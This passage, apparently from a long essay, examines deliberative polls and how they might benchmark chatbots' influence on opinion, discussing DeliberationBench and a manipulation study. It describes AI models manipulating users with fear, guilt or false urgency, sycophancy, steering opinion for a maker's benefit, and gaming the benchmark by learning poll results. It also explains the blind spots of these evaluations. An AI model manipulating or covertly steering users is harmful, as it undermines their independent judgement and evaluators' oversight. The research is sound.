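where n is the number of pairs. Here is an invented example with three people discussing the congestion charge.

| Pair | Agreement on statements (r) | Agreement on options (q) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ann and Carl | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.7, or about 0.53. Ann and Carl disagree about nearly everything, yet they count as no less coherent than Ann and Ben. Ben and Carl lower the score because they see the problem differently but want similar things. Such a mismatch may be a sign of confusion, but a driver who wants emptier roads and a cyclist who wants cleaner air can both have good reasons for supporting the charge.

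Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in the vast majority of 19 deliberative forums, most of all where organizers had first helped the participants work as a group. However, *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) shows that people who answer at random can also score well. Veri uses a related version of the index, which compares how statements and options correlate in two halves of a group. Random answers make both correlations close to zero, so they differ little, which registers as consistency. In his simulations, 100 people answering at random scored 0.68 on average, higher than any of five real Swiss panels after deliberation. He proposes giving less weight to correlations near zero, which changed the real panels' results only slightly.

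A second measure concerns whether people see the options along the same line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, give the example of coal, gas and wind power, which run from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. A person's ranking is *single-peaked* on this line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who puts coal first, wind second and gas last doesn't fit. The measure is

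S = m/n,

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. With three options and no ties, S is always at least 2/3, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

A shared line matters because, without one, the public may have no favourite. Suppose a third of people rank coal first, gas second and wind third, another third rank them gas, wind, coal, and the rest rank them wind, coal, gas. Two-thirds then prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the government chose, most people would prefer another. If everyone's ranking fits one line, this can't happen, and the favourite of the person in the middle beats or ties with every other option.

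List and colleagues found that after deliberation, participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line along which the options could be arranged, especially on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have learned most. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase, so it does not explain the change. They point out that rankings can also line up because people copy politicians who already see the issue that way. The stronger effect among those who seemed to have learned most suggests that understanding played a part, though they may also have been the best at recognizing where the parties stood.

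Neither measure distinguishes a sound view from a coherent mistake. If a briefing wrongly put the congestion charge at £40 a day and everyone believed it, their beliefs and preferences could match perfectly, so high coherence shows little about whether the briefing was accurate or complete. A ranking that looks incoherent can also be sensible. A resident might prefer a £10 charge to none, and none to a £4 charge, because she thinks a small charge would annoy drivers without reducing traffic. On a line from no charge to £10, her ranking has two peaks, and discussion that removed one of them would raise S without improving her judgement. Low coherence is still a reason to check whether people have understood the options.

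### Objections to the ideal itself

Some philosophers doubt that idealized judgment could serve as a standard even if people did change their minds for good reasons. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), question whether one person could take in every relevant perspective. To judge which of several lives would be best for her, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has experienced many ways of life can't experience one of them as a person who has known nothing else would. Rosati adds that anyone who could appreciate all these lives might have changed so much that her preferences would no longer show what was best for the person she had been.

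Participants in a deliberative poll have to do much less. A driver can learn that the congestion charge would cost a cleaner a tenth of her pay without living as a cleaner, and no participant has to combine every perspective, because V averages the verdicts of people who keep their own. A weekend is also unlikely to turn anyone into a different person. But this reply works only if the relevant people are in the room or someone describes their situation well. If one resident in a hundred is a cleaner who starts before the first bus, a random group of 12 has only about an 11% chance of including one. Groups without one depend on the briefing and the experts to describe her situation.

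In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why attitudes formed under ideal conditions should have special authority. Good conditions matter for reading a thermometer because there is a temperature to get right. But if our attitudes determine what is good, there is no independent fact for better conditions to help us detect, so preferring the attitudes we would have under those conditions seems arbitrary. A defender of deliberative polls who thinks policy questions have right answers can accept this argument and treat the closing survey as fallible evidence of those answers.

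Someone who doubts that there are right answers needs another reply. Sobel later argued in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are reacting to. A man who opposes the city's proposed £4 charge thinking it is £40 hasn't yet reacted to the actual proposal, so his informed opinion is a better guide to what he thinks of it. This argument is convincing for factual mistakes, but it is less clear why his opinion should count for more because he formed it in a civil discussion with strangers. Perhaps the best answer is that many people would want their opinions to survive such a discussion, but organizers would have to ask them, and some might have good reasons to say no.

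The order in which people hear the considerations may also affect their verdicts. Someone who hears about the cleaner's pay before the traffic figures might see the charge as a question of fairness, while someone who hears the traffic figures first might see it as a question of congestion. If they then reach different verdicts, Railton's big "if" is false for this issue. Organizers can test for this by randomly varying the order of the arguments between groups. If order matters, they can still estimate the population's average across many orders, but an individual whose answer depends on the order has no single informed verdict.

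A more general reply is that a deliberative poll only has to improve on the opinions people hold without help. Objections to the idea of a perfectly informed judge don't show that a somewhat better-informed citizen judges no better than an uninformed one. But learning more can also move someone further from the view he would hold if fully informed. Suppose a man supports the charge because it would reduce traffic, then turns against it when he learns that it would hurt low-paid workers. If he had also learned that those workers could apply for an exemption, he would have supported it again. A briefing that stopped at the second fact would leave him better informed but further from the view he would hold if he knew all three. Whether a poll improves opinions therefore needs to be tested, especially where no factual error explains the shift.

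### Running the poll again

One test is to hold several independent panels on the same question and see whether they get similar results. Each would have its own random sample, organizers, briefing and experts, but all would use the same questionnaire and meet in the same month, so that the news didn't differ. The organizers should have different sympathies. If a drivers' association and a cycling charity each ran a panel under the usual rules of balance and got similar results, the organizers' outlook would be unlikely to explain them. Sanders suggests a similar experiment in which otherwise identical events differ in the general ethos that the organizers convey.

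Some differences would arise by chance. A panel the size of the one in Dallas provides about as much information as 327 separate interviews, so its result would typically miss the true figure by 2.7 percentage points (one standard deviation). If ten such panels had a standard deviation of five points, the part due to differences between the events would be about

√(5² − 2.7²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The margin of error for any one panel would then be about ten points, nearly twice what its organizers would normally report.

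Existing evidence falls well short of this test. The Texas electricity polls gave similar results but were not fully independent. The only other EU-wide poll before Sanders wrote did not produce the strong shift towards the European Union that he found in 2009, possibly because it dealt with Turkey's possible entry or included fewer questions about the Union. Neblo's 54 student groups are closer to repeated trials. On affirmative action, 35 groups chose the same option out of four, and on each of the other two issues, 32 groups chose the same option. On each issue, two groups picked at random would have reached the same decision less than half the time. But groups of five with no briefing should vary more than panels of several hundred, so these results are weak evidence of how closely full deliberative polls would agree.

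Agreement between panels wouldn't prove they were right. Jang and colleagues' simulated groups also tended to agree, probably because they shared one model's leanings. Human panels can share a mistake too, such as an outdated forecast that every expert accepts. The test is more useful for finding opinions that depend on who ran the event. It need not cost much more than a single poll, because a city that can afford 600 participants could divide them between two organizers. The combined estimate would be about as precise as a single poll's, and a gap of more than about ten points between the panels would be a good reason not to publish a single figure.

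## Using deliberative polls to judge the influence of chatbots

Several deliberative polls on dozens of proposals may be good enough to judge how chatbots influence people's opinions, even if one poll is too uncertain to settle whether a city should have a congestion charge. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried this in *DeliberationBench* by comparing how opinions changed after people talked to a chatbot with how they had changed in deliberative polls on the same proposals.

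### Agreeing on a procedure

Preventing chatbots from changing anyone's mind would not be an improvement. Someone who thinks the congestion charge will cost £40 a day and learns from a chatbot that it will cost £4 has a good reason to think again. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add, in a post about the project (*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*), that developers who rewarded chatbots for leaving opinions alone might end up with chatbots that keep people from changing their minds even when they want to. An evaluator therefore needs a way to tell good influence from bad.

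Supporters and opponents of the charge won't agree on what people ought to think about it, so they won't both accept a test of whether the chatbot moves people towards that view. But they may be able to agree on a fair way of changing people's minds. If both sides accept that a deliberative poll is fair, they have some reason to accept the resulting change of opinion as a standard for judging the chatbot, even if one side dislikes its direction.

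Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polls answer three common worries about AI influence. The first is that chatbots will favour one political side, but talking to fellow citizens who disagree is not a partisan practice. The second is that chatbots will lead opinion away from the truth, but participants in deliberative polls learn facts and hear arguments they would otherwise have missed. The third is that chatbots will bypass people's judgement, but the researchers think poll participants change their minds mainly because they recognize good reasons.

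The last of these is the least secure. Kroner Dale and colleagues openly present it as an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Sanders found that learning explained almost none of the opinion changes in the 2009 European poll. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that somebody has to choose what goes into a briefing, so no poll is completely free of bias.

The benchmark is called procedural because it concerns how views change, not which way they change. That label fits the standard better than it fits the test. People are supposed to trust the polls because of their procedure, but the test compares only the resulting changes of opinion and does not examine what the chatbot did. A chatbot that misled its users into the same changes would therefore do as well as one that informed them.

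### Four thousand conversations

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated the proposals in one of 12 topics, had a text conversation with a chatbot, and rated the proposals again. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the topic and the rest to discuss travel. They also randomly assigned each participant to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

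Participants who discussed the topic could edit a ready-made opening message, which asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. They had to send between two and ten messages, and sent an average of 6.6 over about ten minutes. The model's only instruction was not to reveal its name or its maker's name, so that participants' feelings about a brand would not affect the result. The experiment therefore shows how chatbots influence people without instructions to persuade.

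The 65 proposals came from four polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 American participants in all. Three were editions of America in One Room, on national politics, climate and voting, and the fourth was the American part of the 2023 Meta forum on generative AI. Of the proposals, 29 were on American politics, including a wealth tax and the government bond for newborns, and 36 were on chatbots, such as whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling them.

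The researchers left out subjects on which the relevant facts had changed since the poll, including immigration. That was sensible, but immigration was also the subject on which opinion moved furthest in Dallas. A benchmark that has to exclude fast-changing subjects often can't be used on the ones people are arguing about.

### How opinions changed

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. On the 0 to 10 scale, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. These figures measure gross change, so they include changes caused by careless answers. Opinions changed significantly more than in the control group, which talked about travel, but less than in earlier research in which models were instructed to persuade.

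For the main test, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and for proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). Where a poll had made participants more favourable to a proposal, a conversation with a chatbot tended to do so too. The association also held within each party and among people with different initial views of a proposal. Among the controls, there was no significant association for either set of proposals (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

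The six models had very similar effects. Their effects differed significantly only on targets for US emissions (p = 0.01), and one such result in 12 topics could easily be chance. However, participants did not like the models equally. They rated DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of these qualities. How much people like a chatbot is apparently a poor predictor of how much it influences them.

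The similarity between models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 43 people discussed any given topic with any given model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would fit the averages above, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 0.6 points. One model could therefore have moved opinion on the wealth tax by half a point more than another without the researchers detecting it.

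Opinions became more spread out after the conversations, which the researchers had not expected. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and by 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots, whereas the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

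The contrast in spread may come partly from how the researchers measured it. The spread rose significantly after the conversations, but the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so some of the rise may have come from answering twice. Answering twice can also reduce the spread, as Goyal and colleagues found among the controls in the 2023 Meta forum, so part of the convergence in that poll would have happened without deliberation. A fairer comparison would first subtract the controls' change in each study.

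### How close is the resemblance?

A p-value measures how surprising the observed association would be if no real association existed, not how strong the association is. In an ordinary test that treats each proposal as independent evidence, p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 with this many proposals would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4. Correlations of that size leave more than 80% of the variation in the chatbots' effects unexplained by the polls.

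Treating every proposal as separate also overstates the amount of evidence. Three of the 29 political proposals concern ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections. A person who comes to like it for one type of election will probably like it for the others, so these three proposals provide little more evidence than one would.

On the other hand, the true resemblance is probably closer than the observed correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Both studies measured average changes with some error, because a different set of people would have given slightly different averages. Random errors in the polls have nothing to do with random errors in the chatbot experiment, so they blur whatever relationship exists. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Its size depends on the *reliability* of each set of measurements, meaning the share of the variation between proposals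 that reflects real differences in how far opinion moved:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of polls × reliability of chatbot experiment).

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.35, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the polls and 0.6 for the chatbot experiment. These numbers are invented. The true correlation would then be

0.35 / √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54.

Researchers can estimate the reliabilities by randomly splitting each study's participants into halves and checking how closely the average changes in one half match those in the other. In the polls, they would have to keep all members of a discussion group in the same half.

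The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. With 36 proposals, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.02 to 0.61. After the correction, it runs from 0.04 to 0.94, so the true resemblance could be almost zero or almost perfect. The correction also accounts only for random error. If a poll's briefing was slanted, any change of opinion the slant caused still counts as real.

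Attenuation also matters for the control group. Hewitt and colleagues found no association among controls and concluded from this that the resemblance came from discussing the issue. But there were only a third as many controls, so their averages contain more random error. In the invented example, cutting the sample to a third would lower the reliability of the chatbot experiment from 0.6 to 0.33, and the same true correlation of 0.54 would appear as 0.26. With 36 proposals, a correlation of 0.35 just reaches the usual threshold of significance, but 0.26 does not. The study could therefore have missed a real association among the controls.

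Their conclusion may well be right, since a chat about holidays seems unlikely to move people's views on corporate tax in the same direction as a deliberative poll. But answering the same questions twice might move people's answers to a few of them in that direction. A more direct test would subtract the controls' change on each proposal from the change among people who discussed it, then compare the differences with the changes in the polls.

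It would also help to know how well one deliberative poll predicts another. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark assumes that a different random sample of the public would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. If two independent polls on the same 65 proposals produced changes that correlated at only 0.6, a chatbot that reached 0.5 would be doing about as well as could be expected. If the polls correlated at 0.95, a chatbot's 0.5 would show that something in the conversations was quite different. Nobody has held a second set of polls on these proposals, so we can't say which case is closer to the truth.

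### What a good correlation can hide

*DeliberationBench* concludes in its abstract that the results suggest "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning roughly that the conversations left people with better-founded opinions. This goes further than the evidence. For example, the newborn bond lost support in Dallas, and a chatbot could also lower average support for it either by explaining its cost and what else the money could buy, or by inventing a scandal about a similar scheme abroad. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or only one side of the story.

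A shared bias could also produce the resemblance. Sanders suspected that participants picked up a liberal outlook from organizers. If that is right and chatbots have the same outlook, perhaps because they learned from text that similar people wrote, the two sets of opinion changes would match without either showing what people would think on reflection. The standard could not then be defended by arguing that a fair procedure produced it, because the procedure would not have been quite fair.

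A correlation across many proposals is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose a poll moved opinion up by half a point on 15 proposals and down by half a point on 15 others, and a chatbot produced the same changes except that it reversed one in each direction. The correlation would still be 26/30, or 0.87, far higher than one would expect for real chatbots from the experiment's p-values. But if the two reversals concern what the chatbot's maker may do with its users' conversations, they matter more than the other 28 changes. Hewitt and colleagues consider changes of opinion that would benefit a model's maker especially worrying, and recommend investigating every large divergence separately.

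The correlation also ignores some influences that affect every proposal at once. Analysts can see these by fitting a line,

change after chatbot = a + b × change in poll,

where *a* is the change that the chatbot produces on proposals where the poll changed nothing, and *b* is the size of its effect relative to the poll's. If a chatbot made people one point more favourable to every proposal, *a* would rise by one and the correlation would stay the same. If it moved people three times as far as a weekend of deliberation did, *b* would be 3, and the correlation could still be perfect. Ten minutes with a chatbot shouldn't have three times the effect of a weekend with experts and fellow citizens, and an evaluator would want to know if it did. Reporting *a*, *b* and the proposals furthest from the line would show much more than the correlation alone.

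The main test can miss a chatbot's influence when its effects on different people cancel out. For example, if a chatbot agrees with everyone, people who rated the congestion charge 7 might rate it 8 after talking to it, and people who rated it 3 might rate it 2. If the two groups are equally large, the average stays at 5, so the main test detects no influence, although both groups have become more extreme. AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be why opinions became more spread out, but say that their analysis does not confirm this.

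One of their results suggests that sycophancy isn't the main influence. If chatbots mostly reinforced existing opinions, supporters and opponents of a proposal would tend to move in opposite directions. But the association with the polls held among people with different starting views. The chatbots may still have agreed a little too readily with each person while giving most people arguments that pushed in one direction. The researchers could check by counting how often the chatbot disputed something the user said in the transcripts.

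The absence of convergence isn't necessarily a fault either. People in a deliberative poll hear how a policy would affect others in the room, and they may also soften their views to get on with one another. A user talking to a chatbot does neither. The chatbot's users missed something valuable to an informed verdict if the convergence in the polls came from understanding other people's circumstances, but not if it came from politeness.

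### When the chatbot is right and the poll is wrong

Users' opinions can move away from a poll's result because they are better informed. Suppose participants in a 2021 deliberative poll turned against a congestion charge because it would take a tenth of a cleaner's pay, and the city has since exempted people on low wages. A chatbot that tells users about the exemption may lead them to support the charge. They would then know more about it than the poll's participants did, but the benchmark would count the change against the chatbot.

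Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect many of their 65 proposals to need new polls before long, and they say it would be wrong to penalize a model for exerting a better influence than the poll did. They also note that every participant in both studies was American, and that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy. People in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have other ideas about what makes influence legitimate, so even the agreement on procedure might not extend to them.

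For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to use the benchmark as a training target. They add that a correlation of one is not the ideal. They treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative correlation, as a cause for concern and a positive correlation as mild reassurance, and the method can't support much stronger conclusions.

Training models to match the polls would make matters worse, because a model could learn the poll results and steer users towards them by whatever means worked. Users would then adopt opinions that other people had reached by deliberating in 2019, without deliberating themselves. The correlation would rise, but it would no longer indicate that users had reflected. To find out whether a model had learned the results, developers would need to keep some of them secret, and this would help only until those results became public.

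The benchmark also needs a steady supply of new polls and of people to talk to each new model. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to need fewer people by simulating users and running experiments with humans only when a simulation gives an unusual result. They plan to check the simulations against experimental data first, which is necessary given how badly Jang and colleagues' simulated panels did. A model's success on other tasks is not much evidence that it can simulate these users well. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents a test of how groups of language models reason together, argues that tests based on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, cannot assess reasoning about contested questions of value.

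Even if the simulated users are fairly accurate, a simulation may wrongly give a harmful model a normal result, and nobody would then run the experiment with real people that would reveal the mistake. Evaluators should therefore also run that experiment on a random sample of the models that pass.

### Judging the chatbot by its methods

Other researchers study how a chatbot tries to influence people. El-Sayed and colleagues proposed a framework for studying this in 2024, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues based an experiment on it at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). By their definitions, rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up under scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

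Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs whenever a chatbot tries to manipulate someone, whether or not it succeeds, because the attempt fails to respect the person's right to think for herself. *Outcome harm* occurs if the attempt changes her beliefs or actions in a way that is bad for her. DeliberationBench assesses only outcomes, by comparing them with the polls.

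To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups of people
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model checked the responses for these cues. The researchers had first compared its judgements with those of human annotators on 499 responses.

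Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. The chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A third group read cards that also favoured one side. In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the chatbot's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not.

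The chatbot told to manipulate people gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other version, but the researchers found no significant difference in how persuasive the two were on policy. Both changed more minds than the cards did. The instructions sometimes mattered in the other subjects. On health supplements, people were more likely to switch to the chatbot's side when it had been told to manipulate them.

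People were less likely to come to agree with the chatbot in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. This doesn't show that appeals to fear are ineffective, because the chatbot may have used them on users who were already resisting and would have been hard to persuade anyway. The researchers also tested many relationships between cues and changes of belief without adjusting for the number of tests. They would have to assign cues to conversations at random to find out which ones work.

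These results show why counting cues cannot replace measuring changes of opinion. But measuring how many people a chatbot persuades is not enough either, as Akbulut and colleagues accept. They call their measure persuasive efficacy because both good arguments and manipulation can raise it. A deliberative poll could help by giving some indication of whether people would have moved in the same direction after a fair hearing.

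The table compares the two approaches on some invented cases.

| What the chatbot does | Comparison with a poll | Counting the eight cues |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a deadline to win support for a proposal that the poll's participants also came to support | Misses it | Catches it |
| Calmly gives only the true arguments against a proposal that the poll's participants came to support | Catches it if opinion moves | Misses it |
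| Agrees with whatever each user already thinks | Misses it in the average, but may catch it in the spread | Misses it |
| Tries guilt and fear, and changes nobody's mind | Misses it | Catches it |
| Gives accurate new information that moves people the opposite way from the poll | Raises a false alarm | Raises no alarm |

The second case may be the most important in practice. A calm selection of true facts can mislead people badly, as the disputes over briefing materials show, and a reader looking for threats or false promises will find none. The definition of manipulation might still cover it if the chatbot chose the facts to prevent an informed decision, but a transcript may not reveal why it chose them.

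Evaluators can count cues even where no poll exists. No one has held a deliberative poll on which sleep supplement to buy, and a random sample's average verdict would be of limited use to a particular buyer. Evaluators can also count cues as soon as a model is ready, without waiting months for organizers to assemble and brief several hundred people.

There is less agreement about where manipulation begins. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. They set a much lower threshold themselves, counting the attempt itself as a harm. A chatbot that invents a deadline has therefore done something wrong under their definition even if the user doesn't believe it, though it may not have broken any rule in the Act.

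The list of cues also leaves room for disagreement. If a flood wall is about to fail, an honest warning should frighten the people who live behind it, so an evaluator can call an appeal to fear manipulative only after deciding that the fear is out of proportion to the danger. An engineer can assess the danger from a flood wall, but people disagree about the dangers of immigration or a wealth tax, and an evaluator who favours the tax may hear scaremongering where an opponent hears a fair warning. Deliberative polls were attractive because they seemed to avoid such disputes over substance, and a definition based on methods brings some of them back.

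Researchers could find out how much each approach misses by testing it on a chatbot known to steer people. They would secretly choose three of the 65 proposals and instruct a chatbot to push users in a particular direction on those and behave normally on the rest. One team of analysts would see only the changes of opinion and the poll results, another would see only the transcripts, and each would try to name the three proposals. The first team would probably struggle unless the steering was strong. The correlation between chatbots and polls is about 0.4, so many proposals are far from the fitted line even without steering, and three more would be hard to pick out.

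## Testing one belief that an AI has influenced

A correlation across 65 proposals can't show whether a chatbot misled people about one of them. Suppose many people in a city come to support the congestion charge after discussing it with the same chatbot, and an evaluator suspects they would not support it on reflection. She can test this directly with an experiment on the charge alone, in which she randomly assigns people either to talk to the chatbot or to deliberate.

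### Crossing the chatbot with deliberation

The evaluator recruits people who agree beforehand to do either, both or neither. She asks them to rate the charge from 0 to 10 and divides them at random into four groups, which experimenters call arms. People in two of the arms discuss the charge with the chatbot, while people in the other two spend as long talking to it about travel. One arm from each pair then attends a deliberative event with a balanced briefing, small groups and experts. Finally, everyone rates the charge again. These are the average final ratings in an invented example:

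| | No deliberation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot about travel | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Talked to the chatbot about the charge | 6.5 | 5.8 |

The *direction criterion* is whether the chatbot moved people towards the deliberated average, which is 5.6 here. The chatbot raised support by 1.5 points and deliberation alone raised it by 0.6, so both moved people in the same direction. But the chatbot moved them too far. People who had neither discussed the charge with the chatbot nor deliberated ended 0.6 points below the deliberated average, while those who only discussed it with the chatbot ended 0.9 points above. The evaluator should report the distance as well as the direction, because the chatbot left people further from the deliberated average than they would otherwise have been.

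The *survival criterion* is whether the chatbot's effect remains after people deliberate. Among those who deliberated, people who had discussed the charge with the chatbot rated it 5.8 and the others rated it 5.6. This 0.2-point difference is 13% of the 1.5 points the chatbot added without deliberation, so most of the support it added depended on people not having deliberated.

Low survival isn't always a bad sign, because the chatbot may have moved people to the same average view that deliberation would. Suppose the average were 5.6 after the chatbot alone, after deliberation alone and after both. None of the chatbot's effect would survive, because people who deliberated would have the same average with or without it.

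High survival isn't always a good sign either. Suppose deliberation alone lowered the average to 4.4, and the chatbot and deliberation together produced 5.7. The chatbot would have moved opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation, and 1.3 of its 1.5 points would have survived. It might have given people a false belief that the briefing never corrected, or told them about an exemption for low-paid workers that the briefing left out. The evaluator would have to read the transcripts and check the facts to find out which had happened.

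All four arms have to answer the final survey at the same time, because persuasion fades even if nobody deliberates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If the evaluator surveyed one arm straight after the chatbot conversation and the deliberating arms a month later, she could credit deliberation with a decline that would have happened anyway.

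She also has to decide who deliberates with whom. If the groups mixed people from different arms, those who had discussed the charge with the chatbot could pass its arguments on to the rest, and the deliberated average would no longer be independent of the chatbot. Keeping the arms in separate groups prevents this, but a group in which all ten people have heard the same chatbot's case is unusual, and its members may confirm one another's views. To see how a single user responds to deliberating with people who haven't used the chatbot, she could add some groups with one user in each and analyse only that user's answers.

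### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points between two arms. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to detect. The number 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. With σ = 2.8 and δ = 0.3, she needs about 1,370 people per arm.

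The arms that deliberate need more people, because members of a group influence one another. With groups of ten and the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 1,980 per arm. The whole experiment would need about 6,700 people. Nearly 4,000 of them would deliberate, more than seven times as many as in Dallas.

Even this would probably miss the 0.2-point effect that remains in the example, which would take about 4,460 people in each deliberating arm to detect. Detecting the 1.3-point fall in the chatbot's effect after deliberation, from 1.5 points to 0.2, would take only about 180 people per arm. A city could therefore afford a study large enough to show that deliberation removed most of the chatbot's influence, but perhaps not one large enough to show whether any was left.

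A non-significant result wouldn't show that no effect remained. The evaluator would need an *equivalence test*, in which she decides beforehand how small an effect she is willing to ignore and then shows that the true effect is very probably smaller. If she chose 0.3 points and the true effect was zero, she would need about 2,160 people in each deliberating arm.

If people's initial ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with their final ratings, adjusting for the initial ratings removes 36% of the variance and reduces the required sample from 1,980 people to about 1,270. Using simulated people in the deliberating arms would reduce the number of participants far more, but the experiment would no longer measure what real people think after deliberating. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 became more hostile to the opposing party after reading balanced information, whereas people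 became less hostile.

### A neutral chatbot before a group discussion

The closest published experiments leave out part of this design. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a research assistant. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their position, compared with 31% after a balanced one. But the researchers recorded positions only before and after the chatbot conversation, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted through the discussion with the research assistant.

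In October 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT published an experiment that came closer, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They recruited Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work for Medicaid health coverage, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants read a short neutral briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some examined their views with a chatbot, some did so in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and rated it a third time. In all, 1,173 people in 391 groups finished.

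The researchers told the chatbot to stay strictly neutral. It asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The table shows how far people's ratings moved on average, regardless of direction.

| Preparation | Before the discussion | During the discussion | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Writing | 0.30 | not reported in the text | 0.76 |
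| Video | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but total change did not differ significantly between the three conditions (every p-value was at least 0.43). The first two columns add up to more than the third because some people moved one way and then back. People who watched a video moved by 0.24 points without thinking about the policy, so more than half of the chatbot group's early movement may have come from answering twice.

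Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people or influence them too much. The result does make it unlikely that seven minutes with this chatbot added much to the total amount of change. If the lowest p-value belongs to the comparison with the video, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.21 points less change to 0.09 more.

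It doesn't rule out steering, however, because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The researchers report that the direction of change didn't differ between conditions either, but they ran no equivalence test. The experiment also doesn't show how deliberation affects the influence of a chatbot that favours a side, because this one had instructions not to. Everyone joined a discussion, so no arm shows where people would have ended up without one. The ratings just before the discussion are a fair substitute over such a short period, so repeating the experiment with a chatbot that argues for one side would come close to the four-arm design. Ten minutes of text chat without experts or a moderator would still be a much weaker standard than a deliberative poll.

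Groups that prepared with the chatbot had better discussions, according to a language model that scored every message for qualities such as justification and respect. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. This matters for the full version because a chatbot can change the deliberation that is supposed to test its influence. If people who had used it ended at 5.8 and the others at 5.6, the difference might come from a better discussion rather than from anything the chatbot led them to believe.

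The other result is that people became more extreme during the discussion in the 88 groups, out of 391, where no two members had started on opposite sides. Their views became more extreme by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.04 in groups that included both sides. If a chatbot persuades nearly everyone who uses it, groups of its users will mostly agree, and talking may strengthen its effect. The evaluator would then see high survival even if the chatbot's arguments were poor. She should report the results separately for groups with and without disagreement, and make sure that each group hears an expert from the other side.

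### When AI has already reached the deliberators

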